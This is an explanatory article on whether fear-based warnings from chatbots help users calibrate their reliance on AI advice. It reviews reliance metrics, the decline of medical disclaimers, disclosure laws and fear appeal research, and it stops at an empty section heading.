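# When AI systems warn about their own risks: do fear-based warnings calibrate reliance?

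## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are sometimes wrong, and the companies that run them display warnings saying so. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she can move her flight to the next day without a fee. The chatbot says yes, and a line in small type below the answer reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes." She might change the flight at once, check the airline's fare rules first, or keep her original flight. If the answer is wrong, the warning helps only if it keeps her from acting on it. If the answer is right and the warning puts her off, she gives up a free change needlessly. We therefore need to know how a warning affects what people do with right answers as well as wrong ones.

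Statements like this are self-disclosures, meaning statements to the user from an AI system or its interface about the system's own errors, uncertainty or capacity to do harm. The traveller saw a general notice, which is a fixed warning that appears under every answer. An answer-specific warning appears, or grows stronger, when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Self-disclosures can be dry or designed to alarm the user.

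Reliance means acting on an AI's output. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), people complement an AI only if they rely on it this way. The paper also distinguishes reliance from the quality of the resulting decisions. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is right 95% of the time will decide correctly 95% of the time without calibrating their reliance at all.

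### Doubting, checking and relying

A reader goes through several steps between reading a warning and acting, and the warning can work at one step and fail at the next. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on plausible but false AI answers and separates skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, and a person can do this and still miss the error. The traveller might doubt the answer but change her flight anyway because she is in a hurry. She might check the fare rules but read the paragraph for a different class of ticket and be reassured. Or she might reject a correct answer without checking anything.

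All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, six also examine verification, and two examine skepticism. When acceptance falls after a warning, most of these studies therefore cannot show whether people checked the AI's output and found a mistake or rejected it without checking.

Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice after deciding that it is still the best option. People can also trust an adviser in general but turn down a particular suggestion. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, which has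 little to do with trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

A fall in trust is therefore weak evidence that people's behaviour changed, and no evidence that they now reject wrong answers in particular. A trust score measures trust in the system as a whole, so it will look the same whether a person who trusts a chatbot less goes on to reject more wrong answers, more right answers, or more of both. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source made participants more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated.

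Simple counts of behaviour can mislead too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. If researchers studying warnings count only the wrong answers that people accept, a warning will look successful whenever it makes people accept fewer of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

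### Answering twice

Most recent experiments handle this problem by having participants answer each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this design. Schemmer and colleagues took it from older research on human advisers. They explain that without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant who ends up agreeing with a correct AI judged the advice well or already held the same view.

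If every answer is either right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences of a participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice matches the first answer, because the participant never had to choose between her own view and the AI's. In the other four, the AI is either right or wrong, and the participant either switches to its answer or keeps her own.

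Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied this scheme to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Their 400 participants solved reasoning puzzles from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held. They calculate three measures from the cases of initial disagreement:

- Relative reliance on correct advice (RLR) is the share of right advice that people accept.
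- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that people turn down in favour of their own answer.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR / (1 − RSR).

Since 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice that people accept, the ratio compares how often they accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. An ARR of 1 means that they accept both at the same rate, so they are not discriminating between them, however trusting or suspicious they are in general. A ratio above 1 means that they accept right advice at a higher rate than wrong advice, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

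These measures depend on what researchers count as reliance. On the puzzles, a participant who swapped one wrong answer for another from the AI counted as over-relying. On the jars, where people can move part of the way towards the advice, Bo and colleagues had to choose how much movement amounts to reliance. This choice affects the ratio, which in the group that saw plain advice without a warning was 1.07 if the smallest shift counted and 1.45 if only near-complete adoption did.

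Reliance scores that combine responses to right and wrong advice need careful interpretation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper finds no evidence that the explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

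The two-stage design is also less realistic than ordinary use. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first itself makes people think, and that many users will go straight to the AI. The traveller, for example, asked because she had no answer of her own. Laboratory figures may well show people being more careful than they usually are. Chatbot answers are also harder to mark than multiple-choice options. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they can be partly correct. For example, the chatbot might be right that the airline charges no change fee but omit that the traveller must pay the difference in fare. They also note that on personal matters there may be no agreed right answer.

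### Sensitivity and response bias

A person who accepts less advice after a warning may have become better at spotting errors, or may only have become harder to persuade. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, assigns a separate number to each possibility. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. They call the share of right advice that people accept the hit rate, H, and the share of wrong advice that people accept the false-alarm rate, F. In the terms above, H is RLR and F is 1 − RSR. Then:

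Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person can tell right advice from wrong. The theory treats right and wrong advice as two overlapping bell curves of apparent soundness, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ this way for detection in general. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. Response bias (c) is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to refuse it, whatever its quality.

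An ARR of 1 always corresponds to a d′ of 0, so the two approaches agree on what counts as no discrimination. Above that point they can diverge. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no bias accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice, for an ARR of 2.2. If she becomes more cautious (c = 1) with the same d′, she accepts 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, for an ARR of 4.6. Her ARR has doubled, although she is no better at telling right advice from wrong. A higher ARR after a warning is therefore convincing only if RLR has not fallen, so researchers should report both rates beside the ratio.

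Berger and colleagues calculated these quantities for ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give an ARR of 1.7, a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. People were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned clearly towards refusing it, although the AI was right in 77% of all cases. A warning that only added caution would probably have made their decisions worse.

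The change that would have helped people differed by task. In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own, while the AI reached 87%, so they would have gained by accepting more of its advice. In another, they sorted book reviews into positive and negative with 88% accuracy, compared with the AI's 84%. Their response bias was already close to neutral, so what they could improve was their discrimination.

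It is unclear how far the reluctance applies to current chatbots. Most of the AI systems in these datasets were narrow classifiers, and the only chatbot was an old version of ChatGPT. In a study by Bo and colleagues, participants read a language model's written argument for each answer, and they leaned towards accepting the answers on the reasoning puzzles.

### A worked example

Suppose a user disagrees with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. She does best by following it on the 80 and keeping her own answer on the 20. The table gives invented figures for her behaviour with no warning, after a frightening warning, and after an informative warning that flags answers likely to be wrong.

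| | No warning | Frightening warning | Informative warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 40 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| RLR | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| ARR | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Response bias (c) | −1.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong reliance decisions | 26 | 50 | 14 |

Without a warning, she accepts nine-tenths of the answers and makes 26 wrong reliance decisions, rejecting 8 right answers and following 18 wrong ones. The frightening warning, a simple example of a fear appeal, reduces her acceptance to half of the answers. She now follows only 10 wrong answers, but she rejects 40 right ones, so her wrong decisions rise to 50. A study that measured only over-reliance would miss this increase and show an improvement. Her ARR is still 1, because the warning made her accept fewer answers without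 helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. After the informative warning, she follows as many right answers as she did without a warning but only 6 wrong ones, which reduces her wrong decisions to 14.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such losses into two parts. It compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's advice equally often, but always on the best occasions. Any loss the ideal person still has comes from relying too much or too little, and the rest of the real person's loss comes from poor discrimination. For simplicity, assume the ideal person can recognise every error. Without a warning, the user accepts 90 pieces of advice. The ideal person would accept all 80 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 10 of the user's 26 bad decisions come from accepting too much and 16 from poor discrimination.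 After the frightening warning, the user accepts only 50. The ideal person would still leave 30 right answers unused, so 30 of the 50 bad decisions come from accepting too little and 20 from poor discrimination. After the informative warning, only 2 bad decisions come from accepting too much or too little, and 12 come from poor discrimination.

Guo and colleagues use a less capable ideal decision-maker, who knows only what the available information supports. If nothing in an answer indicates that it is wrong, a general warning about the system could not help a user find the error. Schemmer and colleagues say that people who cannot detect the errors should always follow the AI if it does better than they do on average, and never follow it if it does worse. The user in the example would make 20 wrong decisions by accepting every answer, fewer than she made with no warning and far fewer than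 she made when frightened.

### When blanket caution is reasonable

The analysis so far treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, but often they are not. If following a wrong answer is k times as bad as ignoring a right one, the total harm is 8 + 18k without a warning and 40 + 10k with the frightening warning. These totals are equal when k is 4. When k is 10, the total is 188 without the warning and 140 with it, so the frightening warning reduces harm.

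The break-even point of 4 equals the odds that the AI is right, 80 to 20. When the cost ratio k is higher than that, someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones should refuse all of the AI's advice instead of half, for a loss of 80. The informative warning still does better when k is 10, with a loss of 68. Refusing everything gives a smaller loss only when k exceeds 12, because the odds that an answer she accepts after that warning is right are 12 to 1 (72 to 6).

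Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general formula, which they use in designing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. For them a hit is an error that the person catches, and a false alarm is a true statement that she wrongly changes. The best threshold is:

β* = [Pr(true) / Pr(error)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

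β* is how strongly the evidence must point to an error before the person should treat the answer as wrong. With the costs in the example, and no separate values for correct decisions, it comes to 4/k. If k is 20, the threshold is 0.2, and she should discard an answer even when the evidence moderately favours it. Peh and colleagues accordingly describe over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. They also draw a practical lesson for testing. If examiners reward only the errors that people catch, they reward suspicion, so they should place true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalise people who change them.

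The right level of caution thus depends on both how likely an error is and how serious it would be. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the related result that people who work with alarm systems do best with two thresholds, one for when the system raises an alarm and another for when it stays silent. A chatbot's user can do the same with answer-specific warnings, but not with a general notice that appears every time. A general notice is also the same for every user, whatever is at stake. The traveller stands to lose a day or a fee, while a parent who asks about the dose of a child's medicine and ignores a correct answer may only have to call a pharmacist.

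## What AI systems now tell users about their own risks

Chatbot users see several kinds of self-disclosure, including the line of small type under the traveller's answer. These disclosures differ in source, content and timing.

A company can describe its system's risks in its terms of service or a safety report, which users have to seek out. It can put a label beside the answers, as OpenAI does with "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Or the model can disclose a risk in its answer, for instance by writing that it is unsure which fare rules apply to a traveller's ticket. The model can fit its warning to the question, whereas terms and labels are usually the same for every answer. However, a stock sentence at the end of every medical answer is in effect a general notice, even if the model writes it.

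Some warning labels are more helpful than others because they show readers where to check the output, not just that it may contain mistakes. Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026), an AI-written summary of a New York legislative debate, carries the label "AI makes mistakes", directs readers who want to check the summary to the video of the full meeting, and provides a link for reporting errors.

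The content of a warning matters because different risks call for different responses. If a chatbot can be wrong, the user should check its answers. If it is prone to sycophancy, she should give less weight to its agreement with her. A warning about becoming dependent on a chatbot is a reason to spend less time with it, but not to doubt a particular answer. Warnings about wider dangers are even less relevant to a particular answer. A safety report might explain that a model could help criminals break into computers, but that has no bearing on whether the traveller can change her flight for free. The simplest disclosure is that the user is talking to an AI.

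Disclosures also vary in timing. Users may see them once at sign-up, in a label under each answer, at fixed intervals during a long conversation, or only when software detects a risk, such as a user writing about suicide.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models' answers now contain far fewer explicit medical warnings than they once did. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) compared models released from 2022 to 2025. They used 500 health questions that people commonly type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also asked the models to interpret 1,500 medical images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin. They submitted every question and image to each model three times between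 February and April 2025.

A response counted as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". A suggestion to see a doctor did not count, because it is not a statement about the model.

By this measure, the share of answers to the health questions that had a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models.

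These averages make the trend look smoother than it is. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. The 2025 figure for images also conflicts with the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. The fall to 1% is therefore much better supported for written questions than for images. Companies have also since replaced the models tested.

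Even when disclaimers were more common, they did not always appear where users most needed them. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of those about medication safety, where a mistake about a drug interaction could be dangerous. The models did better with images, adding disclaimers more often when the image showed a serious condition, for which a wrong answer does more harm. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added them for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of the most suspicious ones.

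Sharma and colleagues found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy on the images included fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). This could mean that disclaimers declined because the models improved and needed fewer warnings. But newer models tend to be more accurate and to have fewer disclaimers, so the correlation could simply reflect their release dates. Chatbots were also still inaccurate enough in early 2025 for warnings to have a purpose. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit of five chatbots that February, in which half of the answers to medical questions were inaccurate and incomplete.

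Another explanation is commercial. A chatbot that keeps warning users about the limits of its competence is less pleasant to use, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation and user engagement may take priority over such warnings in language models. They have no direct evidence of this motive and acknowledge that outsiders cannot determine which design changes caused the decline.

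Users may also have lost fewer warnings than the study measured. The researchers queried the models through the interface for software developers, which bypasses the chatbot apps and any labels in them. A company could have removed the disclaimer from its model's answers but kept a notice on the screen. Some models may have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "ask your doctor", which the researchers would have counted as a lost disclaimer.

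### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and these give a further reason to remove stock disclaimers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors. It also ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer less bad, so a model that followed the ranking would hedge only when it had a real chance of being wrong.

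OpenAI gives some of these rules more force than others. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier version, where "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the weakest level, which the context of a conversation can override. The same model may therefore express uncertainty in one product but not in another. The rule against sycophancy is one level higher. The rule that models should provide information without giving regulated advice, such as medical or legal advice, is higher still. Only the business that builds a product on the model can relax that rule.

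In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also treats unnecessary warnings and caveats as a failure to be helpful.

Both companies are asking for something close to an answer-specific warning. If models hedged only their unreliable answers, users could be better informed than they were when a quarter of medical answers contained a stock disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not measure hedging, so their results do not show whether models have replaced uninformative warnings with informative ones or have just stopped warning people. They recommend that future studies measure hedging.

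### What the law requires

Most warnings about errors are voluntary. The main disclosure laws for chatbots address whether users know they are talking to a machine. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) and New York's *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) set reminder intervals for companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Adam's Law (text at CalMatters, 2026) will replace California's rules for children. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it.

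| Rule | Who must get the notice | Required message | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, all ages | Users, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | This is an AI, not a human | No interval set | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243, minors | Users the operator knows are under 18 | This is an AI, and take a break | At least every three hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
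| New York companion law | All users | You are not communicating with a human | At the start, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | People dealing directly with an AI, unless this is obvious | You are interacting with an AI | No interval set | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California Adam's Law | Users under 18 | This is an AI | "Periodically" in long conversations | Starts on 1 July 2027 |

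None of these notices has to mention errors. The traveller already knows that ChatGPT is a computer program, so reminding her would not help her judge its answer about the fee. The reminders could matter more to someone who treats a chatbot as a friend, although some researchers worry that they could distress lonely users. The closest SB 243 comes to a warning about harm is a separate clause that requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

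A three-hour interval also misses many heavy users. In New York, someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening will see the notice at the start and no reminder after that. A Californian teenager who does the same may never see the reminder to take a break. Adam's Law largely avoids this problem by limiting children, by default, to one hour per session and two hours per day. It also requires usage reminders that a child is likely to notice and understand. From 2028, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

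*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties begin on 1 July. The text that removes the three-hour reminder has no such delay, so operators in California may have no duty to remind children at intervals during those six months.

The European rule depends on whether it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are talking to an AI, as quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. A company could argue that nobody mistakes a well-known chatbot for a human. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, nevertheless recommends repeating the notice during use because vulnerable people in particular may forget that they are talking to an AI (*Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*).

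To address flattery and emotional dependence, legislators have restricted how chatbots behave, at least with children. Under Adam's Law, operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from praising children excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. New York's S9051 goes further, banning 12 categories of unsafe features in companion chatbots for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), included among the unsafe features any output that put flattery or sycophancy above the user's safety. Unlike a warning, such a ban does not require a child to notice it and act on it, but regulators must be able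 to recognise the banned behaviour. A policy analyst told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

### Notices and legal liability

Companies also have legal reasons to display warnings. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website, which the chatbot linked to, ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$800. It saw no reason why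 a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not settle whether a label such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" would have protected the airline. But the prospect of such claims gives companies a reason to want proof that they warned every customer. A broad notice under every answer provides it, because no customer can complain that the notice was missing when the chatbot was wrong. A warning that appeared only beside doubtful answers would help the traveller more, but it would expose the company to claims whenever a wrong answer appeared without one.

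New York legislators have considered limits on this use of notices. The January draft of S9051 would have voided any contract term that waived a company's liability for violating the ban. A separate bill (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025) would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate certain licensed professionals. It has been before the Senate Rules Committee since June 2026.

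## How fear-based messages change behaviour

Today's chatbot notices are mostly mild. A company that wanted a stronger effect could describe a patient who fell ill after following a chatbot's wrong advice, and tell users that the same could happen to them. This would be a fear appeal, a message that stresses a danger and the recipient's exposure to it in order to change their behaviour. Health campaigns have used fear appeals against smoking, unsafe sex and drink-driving for decades, and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on them. Almost all of those experiments concern health and safety, so applying their results to AI requires some justification.

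### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a randomised trial of interactive stories about excessive drinking, calls the model one of the most widely applied theories of how fear appeals work. In the model, someone who receives a warning makes two judgements, one after the other.

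Someone reading a fear-based message first judges the threat's severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If they think the threat is small, they stop paying attention to the message, but if they think it is serious, they become afraid and look for a way to stop being afraid.

She then judges whether the recommended action would avert the harm (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she acts on the danger, which Witte called danger control. If she doubts either, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She might put the subject out of her mind, decide that the risk is exaggerated, or resent the message for telling her what to do. Witte called this fear control. In either case, the threat determines how strongly she reacts.

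Sciencer (2016), a blog on behaviour change, contrasts warnings about undercooked chicken with warnings about smoking. Most people who are warned that undercooked chicken is dangerous will cook it for longer. Quitting smoking is much harder, and most smokers already want to quit. A smoker who doubts that she can quit may respond to a frightening message by citing a grandmother who has smoked two packs a day for forty years.

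The traveller could respond to a warning by checking the chatbot's answer or by dismissing the warning. Suppose she reads that chatbots often get fare rules wrong and that passengers have lost hundreds of dollars as a result. If she knows that the airline's website gives the rules for her ticket, she will probably look them up. If she has already tried the website and could not make sense of it, the warning worries her but gives her no way to check the answer, and she may tell herself that the chatbot has always been right before.

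In this model, efficacy is what the recipient believes, not what the message says. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, explain that when a message includes no advice, people fall back on their experience and prior beliefs. The chicken warning needs no instructions because people already know how to cook chicken for longer.

Two simpler models consider only the amount of fear. In the linear model, more fear always produces more behaviour change. In the curvilinear model, change increases up to a moderate level of fear and then declines, because very frightened people avoid or belittle the message.

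### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged these measures when an experiment included more than one.

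Fear appeals had a real but fairly small effect. Averaged across the results, people who saw a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations further in the recommended direction than the comparison group (mean d = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fear appeal was further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

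Most of the experiments did not measure behaviour. For the 70 samples that did, Tannenbaum's (2015) doctoral dissertation, also titled *Appealing to Fear* and based on the same data, reports a d of 0.27 (0.13 to 0.42), about the same as for all outcomes together. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later, and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus vaccination with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many were vaccinated.

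The table gives the effect sizes that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for different kinds of message, recommended action and audience.

| | d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy statement** | | | |
| Included | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Left out | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| **Threat the message stresses** | | | |
| Severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
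| Susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
| **How often people must act** | | | |
| Once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| **Purpose of the action** | | | |
| Detecting a problem | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.49 | 40 |
| Preventing a problem or improving health | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 208 |
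| **Culture** | | | |
| Collectivist | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.66 | 29 |
| Individualist | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.33 | 219 |
| **Audience's progress towards change** | | | |
| Not yet acting | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 150 |
| Already acting | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.54 | 30 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues count two averages as different only if their intervals do not overlap. By that rule, fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can do it. They also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a repeated one, such as exercising. The only other pair in the table without overlap compares messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility with messages that stressed neither. The effect grew by about 0.03 for every ten-point rise in the percentage of women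 in a sample.

These comparisons are between experiments that differ in many ways. Vaccination and exercise campaigns, for instance, differ in more than how often people must act. To test whether frequency itself matters, researchers would have to vary it within one experiment, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

None of the conditions examined produced a reliable backfire, meaning a change opposite to the one recommended. The only negative average effect, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death and discouraged something people do to feel better about themselves, such as tanning. The interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero or positive.

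In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that the benefit levels off, which fits neither of the simpler models. However, the interval is wide enough to include a meaningful gain or loss from more fear. Bigsby and Albarracín add that research comparing the same person's responses at different levels of fear has found a curved relationship, which experiments comparing the averages of separate groups can miss.

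Frightening people is also much easier than changing what they do. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages increased it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In research on driving, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a strong correlation between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid (r = 0.64). Yet across the 27 driving-safety samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on the same three outcomes was only 0.11, with an interval that included zero. A company that tested an alarming AI warning by asking users how worried they felt could therefore badly overestimate its effect on what they do.

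### The dispute over efficacy

Researchers agree that efficacy matters, but they disagree about what happens without it. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement has less effect than one with it, and perhaps none, while the strong hypothesis is that such an appeal backfires. Their results support the weak hypothesis, since messages without efficacy statements still had a positive average effect of 0.21.

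Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion using much stricter inclusion criteria. Only six studies had both measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that every combination of high and low occurred. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Six studies are few, but the results suggest that raising efficacy when threat is high does more than raising threat when efficacy is high. They concluded that campaigners should use threats only if a pilot study has shown that their campaign raises efficacy.

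In 2018, Kok, Peters and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that frightening people changes their behaviour as intended only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that people with low efficacy react defensively. Seven commentaries followed, many of them about the pictures of disease on cigarette packets. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, identified two main grounds for the criticism, that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work without high self-efficacy and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, the pictures should do little for the smokers they are meant to help. Brewer, Hall and Noar replied that pictorial warnings do increase quitting. Health organisations also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021),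 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that threats have at best a small effect on people who doubt they can act, unless the campaign also raises their efficacy. Brewer and colleagues, for example, defended the pictures but thought they would probably work even better with a self-efficacy message. Both sides accepted that people start and stop smoking for many reasons besides their view of the risk. They still disagreed about whether threatening people who have low efficacy does harm.

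The two groups disagree partly because they use "efficacy" in different senses. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, whereas Kok and colleagues were concerned with people who believe they cannot act. Samples that saw no efficacy statement probably included many people who already knew how to protect themselves. The positive average effect in those samples is good evidence that leaving out the statement does not generally make a message backfire, but much weaker evidence about people who feel helpless.

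Some experiments come closer to testing the strong hypothesis. In one of those that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, Wong and Cappella showed smokers antismoking messages. The threat had a large effect on intentions to quit when the message was high in efficacy (d = 0.81) and no effect when it was low (d = −0.01), as the weak hypothesis predicts. Other researchers went further and told participants that the recommended action was difficult or unreliable. Bigsby and Albarracín found eight comparisons in which the message undermined both kinds of efficacy, and the average effect was still slightly positive, at 0.17. Eight comparisons cannot rule out harm to particular people, but the weak hypothesis has far better support than the strong one.

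### Which kind of efficacy to state

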